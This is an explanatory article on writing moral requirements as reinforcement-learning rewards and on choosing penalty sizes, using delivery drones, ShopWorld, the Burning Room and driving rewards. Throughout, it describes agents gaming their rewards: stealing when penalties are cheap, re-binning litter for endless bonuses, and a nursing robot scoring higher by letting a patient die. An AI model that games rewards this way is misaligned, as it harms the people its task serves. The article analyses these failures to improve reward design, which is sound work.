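# Writing Moral Requirements as Reward Functions, and the Problem of Choosing the Numbers

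## What does it mean to write a moral requirement as a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, drive simulated cars or control robots. Some of these programs can help or harm people, and a designer who wants one to act morally has to express in numbers how good or bad its actions are. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how machines can behave ethically, have adopted this approach over roughly the past decade.

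Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, give the example of a medicine-delivery drone that loses 10 points for every minute of delay to a patient. Somebody has to explain why the penalty is 10 and not 50, and whether the same figure would still work in a different environment. The number has no meaning on its own. It sets how much a minute of delay counts relative to everything else the designer scores. Suppose the designer also deducts 30 points for flying low over a school playground, and going around it takes two extra minutes. At 10 points a minute, the detour loses 20 points, so the best-scoring drone goes around. At 50 points a minute, the detour loses 100, so the best-scoring drone flies over the children, even though the playground penalty hasn't changed.

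### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The drone is the *agent*, the system that observes its situation and chooses actions. The *state* describes that situation, including where the drone is, how much battery it has left, and how strong the wind is. An *action* is something the drone can do in a state, such as climbing or turning north. The *reward function*, written $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to each action in each state. A negative number is a *penalty*. Some researchers write $R(s,a,s')$ instead, so that the number also depends on the state $s'$ that the action leads to. The choice of notation matters little because averaging over the possible next states turns the longer form into the shorter one, as *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) points out.

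A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of a task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This matters for moral requirements that arise from past events. If the drone's operator promised to serve one patient first, the promise can affect the reward only if the designer has made it part of the state.

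The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for each step it lies in the future. A drone that is late for two minutes and then earns 50 points for arriving has, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a return of $-10 + 0.9 \times (-10) + 0.81 \times 50 = 21.5$. Choosing a discount factor means judging how much the future matters, since at 0.9 a harm twenty steps away counts for about 12 per cent of the same harm now. Designers often choose it for other reasons. Rigley and colleagues, for example, arrived at values between 0.6 and 0.96 by tuning them along with the learning rate.

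A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Because the agent maximises the whole sum of rewards, the best policy can include a penalised action. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that such an action is bad locally, because its own reward is negative, but good globally, because the optimal policy includes it. This is sensible planning when the penalised action is waiting out a gust of wind. But when the penalty represents a moral requirement, the best policy violates that requirement whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

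Q-learning is a common way to find such a policy. The agent keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return it will get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as it can from then on. After every step it corrects that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each correction moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate for "fly round the hill" is 0. The drone tries it, loses 10 points, and ends up in a place where its best action has an estimated value of 20. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is $-10 + 18 = 8$, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.8. Over many flights, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates settle on the true values, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Where there are too many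 states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. This procedure doesn't check the reward function, so if 10 points was a poor guess at what a minute's delay is worth, more training makes the agent better at acting on that guess without correcting it.

### Task reward and moral reward

The *task reward* is what the agent receives for doing its job. The *moral reward* represents how right or wrong, or how good or bad, its actions are. In a Pac-Man experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, the task reward is 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for eating all the dots and 200 for eating a frightened ghost, even though the moral requirement is to leave the ghosts alone.

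It is harder to say whether the drone's penalty is moral. A courier firm might penalize its drones 10 points a minute because late parcels lose customers. When the parcel is a defibrillator for someone in cardiac arrest, the same 10 points represent the patient's falling chance of survival. The two programs could contain the same line of code, and only the designer's reason for writing it would make one penalty moral.

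Knoks and Slavkovik think designers should keep the two separate. They treat morality as a domain with its own standard, independent of the agent's goal, because what serves the goal best is sometimes morally wrong. On their view, the natural first step is to write a distinct reward function for the moral domain, which can then be used to judge actions and policies as morally good or bad. A designer can still add the two functions together, as $R_{task} + w R_{moral}$. But then someone has to choose the weight $w$, which is the same problem as choosing between 10 and 50.

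The content of a moral reward depends on what one takes morality to require. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, describe the philosophical theories that machine ethics uses most. *Consequentialism* holds that the best action is the one with the best outcome, usually the most happiness and the least suffering. *Deontology* starts from duties, which are norms that allow or prohibit certain actions. *Virtue ethics* focuses on the character traits of the person acting, such as honesty or compassion.

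A consequentialist would look at how the patient's chance of survival drops with each minute the drone takes. A deontologist might add that the drone must not film people in their gardens, even if the footage would help it find a faster route. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the drone consistently reports its arrival time honestly, even when a false report would score better. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) match these theories to parts of a reinforcement learning system. Consequences tend to enter as rewards, duties as constraints or as monitors that check the agent while it runs, and virtues as lasting dispositions of the policy, though many researchers write duties as penalties.

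Philosophers call an act *supererogatory* if it is praiseworthy but not required. For example, a drone flying home with an empty hold might circle over a lost hiker until rescuers come. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work that treats such acts separately from requirements. It has one reward function for the agent's individual objective and two for morality: a normative reward that penalises violations of requirements, and an evaluative reward for praiseworthy acts.

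The split is useful to people who read the reward function, but it doesn't necessarily change what the agent does. In a single choice, a learning agent responds only to the difference in reward between its options. Giving +5 for helping the hiker and 0 for flying on therefore creates the same incentive as giving 0 for helping and −5 for flying on, even though the first pair of numbers represents helping as a kindness and the second represents it as a duty.

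There are four main ways to get a moral requirement into an agent:

- Add a hand-set penalty: the designer picks a number by judgement and trial, such as −10 per minute, and puts it into the same reward function as the points for the job.
- Keep a separate moral reward: the agent receives several rewards side by side instead of one sum, an approach known as multi-objective reinforcement learning, and the designer decides how to trade them off.
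- Impose a constraint outside the reward: the designer rules out certain actions or outcomes, and the agent maximises its task reward with what remains.
- Learn the reward from people: an algorithm works out the numbers from what people do, which is inverse reinforcement learning, or from how they judge the agent's behaviour.

### From rules to rewards

Rewards came to machine ethics fairly late. Knoks and Slavkovik note that logic-based methods dominated the field for most of its history, and Abel and colleagues describe several of them. In Briggs and Scheutz's architecture, a robot given an instruction first checks a list of conditions, including whether it knows how to do the task and whether doing it would violate a normative principle. If it can prove that the task is unsafe, it refuses. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello used deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission.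 MedEthEx, a system for medical decisions, started with a fixed list of duties, any of which a stronger duty could override, and learned their order of strength from dilemmas with known answers.

Abel and colleagues object that somebody has to supply these systems with rules or duties in advance. A robot that meets a situation its rules do not cover has nothing to reason with. It also has no way to act sensibly while it is unsure what is right, or to find out. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello had themselves named another open problem, which was what the robot should do when the people around it ignore the obligations it has deduced for them.

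A 2016 paper at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence proposed treating the true moral reward function as a hidden fact about the world, which the agent can learn about by observing and asking. The first test was a deliberately silly dilemma called Cake or Death, in which the agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns 1 point if cake is the right answer, killing earns 3 if death is, and everything else earns 0. If both answers are equally likely, baking straight away has an expected reward of 0.5 and killing straight away 1.5. The best policy is to ask a companion first, which carries no penalty and brings the expected reward to 2, before discounting.

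That is a reasonable demonstration that a reward maximiser can have reason to seek moral information. It also shows how much the result depends on the numbers chosen. Without the option of asking, the maximiser would choose killing over baking only because someone assigned 3 points to killing and 1 to baking. Knoks and Slavkovik object along similar lines. If the function awards 3 points for killing, then killing is by construction the morally best act in that state, and "sensible" here means only "maximises expected reward".

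Other researchers soon tried to avoid writing the moral part by hand. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the goal. They combined a policy drawn from human behaviour with the one the agent learns for its task, so that the designer could concentrate on the task.

Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the reasoning behind the trend roughly as follows: moral good and evil are further goals that a user can specify, a reward function can express any such goal, and standard training can then produce an agent that pursues it. They call this reasoning sensible but very general, and they complain that it often bypasses moral philosophy. Writing a moral requirement as a reward also makes the moral judgement less visible. Anderson and Anderson, two of the founders of machine ethics, warned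 in 2011 against leaving ethical issues to programmers. Rigley and colleagues observe that programmers who work with rewards still set the punishments by their own intuition. A punishment of −10 is harder to dispute than a written rule, which anyone who can read it can argue with.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) give the fullest count of this work in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review of publications up to the start of January 2024. Their search of seven databases returned 605 results, which they cut to 62 and then, after a stricter relevance check, to 48. They sorted the studies by the component of reinforcement learning that each changes. Twenty-two change the reward function, eight the policy, three the value function (the agent's estimates of future return), two the objective function and four something else, such as the set of available actions.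 Four studies appear under both the reward and another component, so 13 change only something other than the reward.

Some of those 13 studies still face the problem of choosing numbers. Studies that change the policy typically use inverse reinforcement learning, so they often still rely on a learned reward. One of the two that change the objective uses what Ghasemi and Crowley call affinity-based reinforcement learning. It subtracts from the agent's expected reward a weight $\lambda$ times a penalty that grows as the policy departs from a template of virtuous behaviour. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that choosing the weight and the template can be hard.

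Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted the studies by type of algorithm, and their categories match the list of methods above fairly well. They put 14 studies under ordinary reinforcement learning, 13 under multi-objective, seven under inverse and three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning. They found that publications rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year they covered. Their search terms included "value alignment" but no phrase for training language models on human feedback, so the figures describe machine ethics in the narrower sense.

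The review is less informative about which morality these agents follow, because most of the studies don't specify one. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore labelled a study deontological if it wrote down norms and consequentialist if it didn't mention any, which makes consequentialism partly a default. They counted 12 deontological studies, 11 consequentialist and four based on virtue ethics, while 13 took their standard from human judgement. These counts show which methods are popular but not which work better, since very few teams used the same test environment and they generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics.

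## How does the size of a penalty change behaviour?

Suppose a delivery drone can save time by cutting low across a road. The shortcut earns the drone 2 points, but one time in a hundred it hits a cyclist. The designer wants a penalty large enough to keep the drone on the safe route, which we assume for now carries no risk.

Write $g$ for the gain, $p$ for the probability of harm, $k$ for the number of steps between the shortcut and the harm, and $c$ for the size of the penalty. Compared with the safe route, the shortcut changes the drone's expected return by

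$$g - p\gamma^k c$$

The drone takes the shortcut whenever this is positive, so the penalty deters it only if

$$c > \frac{g}{p\gamma^k}$$

With $g = 2$, $p = 0.01$ and an immediate collision, the penalty must exceed 200. If the harm comes 20 steps later and the discount factor is 0.95, discounting reduces the penalty to about 36 per cent of its value, so it must exceed about 558, even though the cyclist's injury is equally bad. On a quieter road, where the drone hits someone once in ten thousand crossings, the penalty must exceed 20,000 even if the harm is immediate.

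So the penalty needed to prevent a wrong depends on the environment as well as on the wrong itself. A consequentialist might not mind, since a large enough benefit may justify a very small risk of harm. On that view, the designer should set $c$ to the badness of the injury and accept whatever the drone then does. But a designer who wants the drone never to cut across the road is using $c$ as a deterrent and has to raise it as the road gets safer, so $c$ no longer measures how bad the injury is.

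Raising the penalty also tends to change behaviour abruptly rather than gradually. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an action gains 1 point and leads to failure one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1, a penalty of 10 exactly cancels the gain. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is lower than that and never takes it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two is equally good. A designer who would tolerate the action one time in ten therefore can't choose a penalty that reliably produces that rate.

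### Why the threshold moves

Delay is the most dangerous term in the formula to misjudge because the required penalty grows exponentially with it. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that loses points while it stays there, gains them while it falls, and breaks when it reaches the floor. With the settings they plot, their formula gives a break-even penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five. They advise designers to penalise the earlier of two causally linked failures. For the drone, that means applying the penalty when it enters a path from which it can no longer avoid the cyclist. If it enters that path immediately, the required penalty drops from 558 back to 200.

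Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a threshold that covers every possible shortcut at once, provided that actions have predictable results. They assume that once harm has become unavoidable it arrives within $H$ steps, and that the agent then pays the penalty at every step for ever. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{min}$ and $r_{max}$, a safe action always beats an unsafe one when

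$$c > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, getting an agent to accept a ten-step delay requires a penalty of about 0.11 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. For a hundred-step delay, the equivalent single penalty is about 173.

Chance makes the problem harder. If the safe route also carries some risk, what matters is the difference in risk between the two routes, and the penalty has to grow as that difference shrinks. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this into a formula for tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state:

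$$c > (R_{max} - R_{min})\frac{D}{C}$$

$D$ is the longest average time any policy takes to finish, and $C$ is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of ending safely. The formula applies the break-even rule to the worst case. Its numerator is the most a dangerous policy could gain, and $C$ replaces $p$. With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and $D = 20$, the penalty must exceed 22 if the agent fully controls the outcome ($C = 1$) and 220 if $C = 0.1$. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid with a lava pit and had it estimate its own penalty as it learned. The estimate grew as they made the agent's moves more random.

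The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the reward gives 1 point only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero is enough. When it gives 1 point for being near the target at any speed, the satellite can collect points while moving fast towards failure, and the penalty has to reach 111. A different reward, which deducts points for high speed and for using the thruster, requires a penalty of 136.

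### ShopWorld

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a toy problem in which an ordinary reward maximiser learns to steal. An agent with 50 dollars is in a shop that sells a trinket for 30 dollars. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, which can buy it, steal it or leave without it. The agent loses 100 points if the shop catches it stealing, and 0.1 points for every step it spends in the shop.

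Ignoring the small time cost, buying is worth $60 - 30 = 30$. If the shop catches a thief with probability $p$, stealing is worth $60 - 100p$, because Arnold and colleagues pay the trinket's value to any agent that leaves with it. Stealing beats buying when

$$60 - 100p > 30$$

which means whenever the chance of being caught is below 0.3. This is the break-even rule again, with $g$ equal to the 30 dollars that the thief saves. A shop that catches one thief in twenty would need a penalty above 600.

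Small changes to the rules move the threshold a long way. If a thief who gets caught also had to give the trinket back, stealing would be worth $60(1-p) - 100p$, and the agent would steal only if $p$ were below 0.1875. If the shop instead raised the price to 50, the agent would steal if $p$ were below 0.5. Neither change obviously makes theft more or less wrong.

Another problem is that the penalty of 100 applies only if the agent is caught. If waiting for the shopkeeper to turn away lowered the chance of capture, the agent would have good reason to wait. Each percentage point of reduction would raise its expected return by 1, as much as it loses by spending ten more steps in the shop. In a simulation, though, the program already tracks whether the agent has paid, so the designer could penalise leaving with an unpaid trinket, caught or not. A penalty of just over 30 would then be enough.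 This isn't possible when the designer can't observe the wrong itself and has to penalise some sign of it.

Arnold and colleagues instead use the example to argue against learning morality by imitation, since an agent that imitated these shoplifters would learn to shoplift.

### The Burning Room

Deterring a known wrong is only part of what a moral reward has to do. In the Burning Room, a dilemma that Abel and colleagues devised, the robot also has to decide whether to find out what its owner values. The owner sends the robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route runs through the fire, which destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire, but with probability 0.05 the object burns before the robot reaches it. The robot doesn't know whether the owner cares more about the object or about the robot, and it can ask. The rewards are:

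- +10 for bringing the object to safety by the short route
- +6 for bringing it to safety by the long route
- −10 if the fire destroys the object
- −20 if the fire destroys the robot and the owner values the robot more
- −5 if the fire destroys the robot and the owner values the object more
- −0.5 for asking

If there is no fire, the robot should take the short route, which earns 10. If there is a fire, Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask first, then take the short route if the owner prefers the object and the long route if the owner prefers the robot. They value the long route at 5.7 whichever the owner prefers, and the short route at 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot.

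These values don't support the conclusion if the robot thinks the two preferences equally likely. Asking costs 0.5 and leads to 5.7 half the time and 6.5 the other half. Without discounting, that comes to

$$-0.5 + \frac{5.7 + 6.5}{2} = 5.6$$

Taking the long route straight away is worth 5.7, so the robot doesn't ask. Discounting makes asking even less worthwhile. Asking would be worthwhile only if the robot were more than 62.5 per cent sure that the owner prefers the object.

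The conclusion holds if the calculation includes a penalty that Abel and colleagues list but leave out. Their value of 5.7 for the long route is $0.95 \times 6$, which includes the successful trips but not the 5 per cent of trips on which the object burns. Subtracting the penalty for burning, $0.05 \times 10$, lowers the route's value to 5.2. Asking is then worth $-0.5 + (5.2 + 6.5)/2 = 5.35$, so the robot asks. But it would stop asking if the discount factor fell below about 0.974.

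The two values for the short route are also inconsistent. The −11 is $0.7 \times (-20) + 0.3 \times 10$, which assumes that a robot that burns delivers nothing. The 6.5 is $0.7 \times (-5) + 10$, which assumes that it delivers the object anyway. If a robot that burns delivers nothing, the short route is worth $0.7 \times (-5) + 0.3 \times 10 = -0.5$ even to an owner who prefers the object. The robot would then take the long route whatever the answer, and asking would lower its reward by half a point for no benefit.

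| With a fire, even odds and no discounting | Long route at once | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 5.7 | 5.6 | Long route |
| Adding the penalty for a burnt object | 5.2 | 5.35 | Ask |
| Also assuming that a burnt robot delivers nothing | 5.2 | 4.7 | Long route |

All three rows use the same rewards and the same possible owner preferences. A difference of a fraction of a point in how those rewards are counted determines whether the robot consults its owner about a moral question, and three careful researchers made a counting mistake in a problem with six rewards.

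Abel and colleagues say their agent won't gather information when doing so is heavily penalised, so it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. This holds only if the designer has already attached a large enough penalty to the experiments, and the designer has to find that number the same way as any other.

### Which changes leave the best policy alone?

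Half a point can reverse a decision, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent does. If ShopWorld counted in cents, the trinket would be worth 6,000, its price would be 3,000 and the penalty 10,000, and the agent would still steal whenever $p$ was below 0.3. Multiplying only the penalty can change what the agent does, which is why designers adjust it.

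Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another safe change while studying *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Over $n$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted extra rewards sum to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it can't affect which policy is best.

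In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) shows what goes wrong without the cancellation. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. By doing this forever, it can collect more than the 100 points it would get for finishing. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each step back, as a potential would, the round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in practice in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around the starting point because they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away.

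The term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ left over when a task ends can still affect the agent's behaviour. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this problem and Grzes's remedy, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward is safe in every environment. Many more changes are harmless when the environment is fixed, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Raising a penalty that already deters is one example. In a shop that catches one thief in twenty, an agent with a penalty of 700 and an agent with a penalty of 800 both pay, so testing there would not reveal any difference between them. If they move to a shop that catches one in twenty-five, where the break-even penalty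 is 750, the agent with the 700 penalty steals and the other still pays.

A designer adds a moral penalty because the task reward alone makes the wrong policy best, so the penalty can't be one of the changes that the theorem guarantees will leave the best policy the same. A moral reward that is purely a difference of potentials might speed up learning, but it won't make the trained agent behave any better.

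### A constant can change everything

Adding the same number to the reward at every step can change which policy is best when the agent controls when the task ends, but not when every policy runs for the same number of steps. Suppose a careful route takes 8 steps, a harmful shortcut takes 3, both end in a reward of 20, and the designer sets a penalty of 4 for taking the shortcut. Without discounting, the careful route scores 20 and the shortcut 16. If the designer then deducts 1 point per step to encourage promptness, the careful route scores 12 and the shortcut 13, so the agent takes the shortcut even though the moral penalty is still 4.

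*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic problems for algorithms that learn from people, includes two tasks that isolate the effect. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. The best policy is to keep moving in the task where every step earns +1, and to end the episode immediately in the task where every step earns −1.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) finds the same thing in simulated bodies whose episode ends when they lose their balance. If the rewards are negative, falling over early can be a good strategy. The usual fixes are a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" for every step the body stays up, but the designer has to choose the size of these too.

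In a moral setting this could be much worse than a fall. A simulated nursing robot might lose 1 point for every minute its patient is in pain, in a program that ends the episode if the patient dies. Sixty minutes of careful treatment would lose 60 points, while a death after five minutes would lose 5. Unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 55 for the death, the highest-scoring policy lets the patient die. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends treating the value of the final state as a setting to tune, and raising it when rewards are negative so that the agent finishes quickly. That is sensible for a maze, but here it would raise the score for letting the patient die.

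Another remedy is to make every episode equally long, for instance by continuing to count steps after the task is over. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a version in which the agent stays in the final state and collects 0 for ever. This sets the value of ending at 0, which is still better than −1 a minute, so the nursing robot's designer would have to keep applying the penalty after the death as well.

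### Penalties that are too large

Small penalties fail, but Massiani and colleagues prove that an enormous one does not harm the best policy as long as the agent can avoid failure with certainty. Once the penalty is above the threshold, the best policy never incurs it, so raising it further does not change that policy. But they expect large penalties to cause harm where no policy can guarantee safety, which is true of most situations in which a machine moves among people.

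Suppose the drone from the earlier example earns 50 points for a delivery, but even its most careful flight has a 5 per cent chance of causing some harm. If the penalty for harm is $c$, the careful flight has an expected return of $50 - 0.05c$. This is negative when $c$ is above 1,000, so a drone with no other way to deliver does best to stay on the ground. A shortcut that gains 2 more points and raises the risk to 5.1 per cent has a higher expected return than the careful flight at any penalty below 2,000, but that return is itself negative above about 1,020. With both options available, no penalty for the harm makes the drone deliver carefully, because it does best to take the shortcut when the penalty is below about 1,020 and to stay on the ground when it is higher.

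As in ShopWorld, the solution is to penalise carelessness itself. With a penalty of 500 for the harm and a separate penalty of 3 for taking the shortcut, whether or not harm occurs, the careful flight is worth 25 and the shortcut 23.5. To set the second penalty, the designer has to know in advance what carelessness looks like.

Large penalties also slow learning. In the lava grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Agents given small penalties ended up in the lava, while those given large ones took longer to train. When Thomas and colleagues increased the penalty for simulated walking robots, the robots committed substantially fewer safety violations but made slower progress on the task.

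The Q-learning rule shows one reason for this. Suppose the drone has learned that the original shortcut is worth 2, and then has its first accident, with a penalty of 200. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls from 2 to −18 in a single update. The estimate takes 22 harmless crossings to rise above zero again, and the drone now makes those crossings only when it explores at random. If the job itself carries the penalised risk, the agent may spend much of its training avoiding the job.

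Nangue Tasse and colleagues concede that their method makes agents very risk-averse and treats every unsafe state as equally bad. To distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby, they suggest giving the lesser harm a fraction of the full penalty. But their formula guarantees safety only at the full penalty, so the agent may still break a vase when doing so increases its total reward.

### Bonuses that pay for trouble

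Rewarding good deeds avoids some of these problems and creates the opposite one. Suppose a park robot earns 20 points for finishing its round, which ends the episode, and 5 points for each piece of litter it puts in the bin. Nothing stops it from taking a piece out and putting it back. If one cycle takes two steps and the discount factor is 0.9, doing this for ever is worth

$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 26.3$$

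so the robot never finishes its round. Charging 5 points for each piece it takes out isn't quite enough, because the charge comes one step after the bonus and counts for only 4.5. The shaping formula gives the right figure. A potential difference of 5.56 between litter in the bin and litter on the ground pays 5 for binning a piece and charges 5.56 for taking it out, and the cycle earns nothing.

Shaping also removes the reason to pick up litter, at least over an endless task, because it never changes the best policy. A designer who wants a clean park could instead give a small reward for every step on which the ground is clean. The robot then gains nothing by making a mess, but it has a reason to keep the episode going, so the designer has to raise the reward for finishing to offset this.

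The same difference separates two ways of scoring help for a lost hiker, +5 for helping or −5 for flying on. They are equivalent in a single choice but not over many flights. If helping earns +5, the drone gains by seeking out lost hikers or, if it can, by leading walkers off the path. If flying on loses 5, meeting a hiker never earns anything and usually delays the drone, so it does best to fly where it won't see one.

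## How do designers choose the numbers, and how well does it work?

Designers mostly choose the numbers by trial and error. They write down a penalty, train an agent, watch what it does, and adjust the penalty until the behaviour looks right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The practice continues in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes a simulated car that takes passenger requests. The car's designers chose 2 points for good behaviour, −10 for unsafe behaviour and −50 for severe violations "after empirical fine-tuning".

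This approach has some merit, because a designer who can recognise bad driving doesn't need to know what −50 means, as long as it produces good driving. But the designer only catches faults that occur while they are watching, and a shortcut that hits a cyclist once in ten thousand crossings may look safe for a long time.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students. Each had an hour and was paid $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

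The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The designer picks four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is correct by definition, and every available algorithm could learn from it.

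Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added other incentives. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53 per cent still submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. Rigley and colleagues are therefore wrong to cite this study as showing that experts needed four attempts to design an effective reward.

One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. The ranking looks sensible, and it works when the food is three steps from the water. When the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, so the best policy is to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 a step.

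Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants set their numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent remarked that rewards add up over time. This is a bad sign for moral rewards, because a designer with a moral requirement in mind will naturally start by ranking how bad each outcome is. Even if the ranking is right, the agent can behave badly, because many small rewards can add up to more than an occasional large one.

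Which numbers worked best also depended on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a participant's final choice scored 1,031 and a rejected one scored 138,092. A team that upgrades its training algorithm may therefore have to retune its moral penalty.

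This was one toy task, and working designers have more than an hour. But the participants could check their work against an agreed measure of success, which the designer of a moral reward lacks.

### What crash rate would a driving reward accept?

Published research on driving has similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. All eight teams that explained how they had chosen their rewards had used trial and error.

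The penalties for a collision ranged from 0.00002 points to $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. These figures mean little without the car's other rewards for comparison. The smallest penalty comes from a reward function published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator. That function also gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress, so a crash loses the car as many points as it would earn by driving 0.02 millimetres, plus any points it would have earned on the rest of the trip.

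Knox and colleagues suggest a simple check of a reward function: comparing its score for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with its score for one that never leaves its parking space. On a one-kilometre trip, the CARLA reward gives about 501 points for the crash and 0 for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave the crash the higher score, although one of those was for a racing game.

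For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One of these, by Isele and colleagues, trains a car to turn at an intersection. It deducts 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and it adds 1 for completing the turn. Assuming that the turn takes 4 seconds and that the car has 20 seconds before time runs out, the returns without discounting are:

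| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway through the turn | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked until time runs out | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Complete the turn | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |

If the car completes the turn with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car completes slightly more than five turns for every crash. The turn is about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The stricter of the two reward functions requires about 1 kilometre between collisions. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

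The same arithmetic shows how large the penalty would have to be. Each completed turn is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked, and a crash with penalty $c$ is worth $c - 0.9$ points less. For a standard of $N$ completed turns per crash, the designer needs

$$c = 1.8N + 0.9$$

The drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres between crashes, the length of 100,000 of these turns, so matching that standard requires a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. The comparison is a little unfair because turning across traffic is more dangerous than most driving. But even if the turn were a hundred times more dangerous per metre, the penalty would have to be about 1,800.

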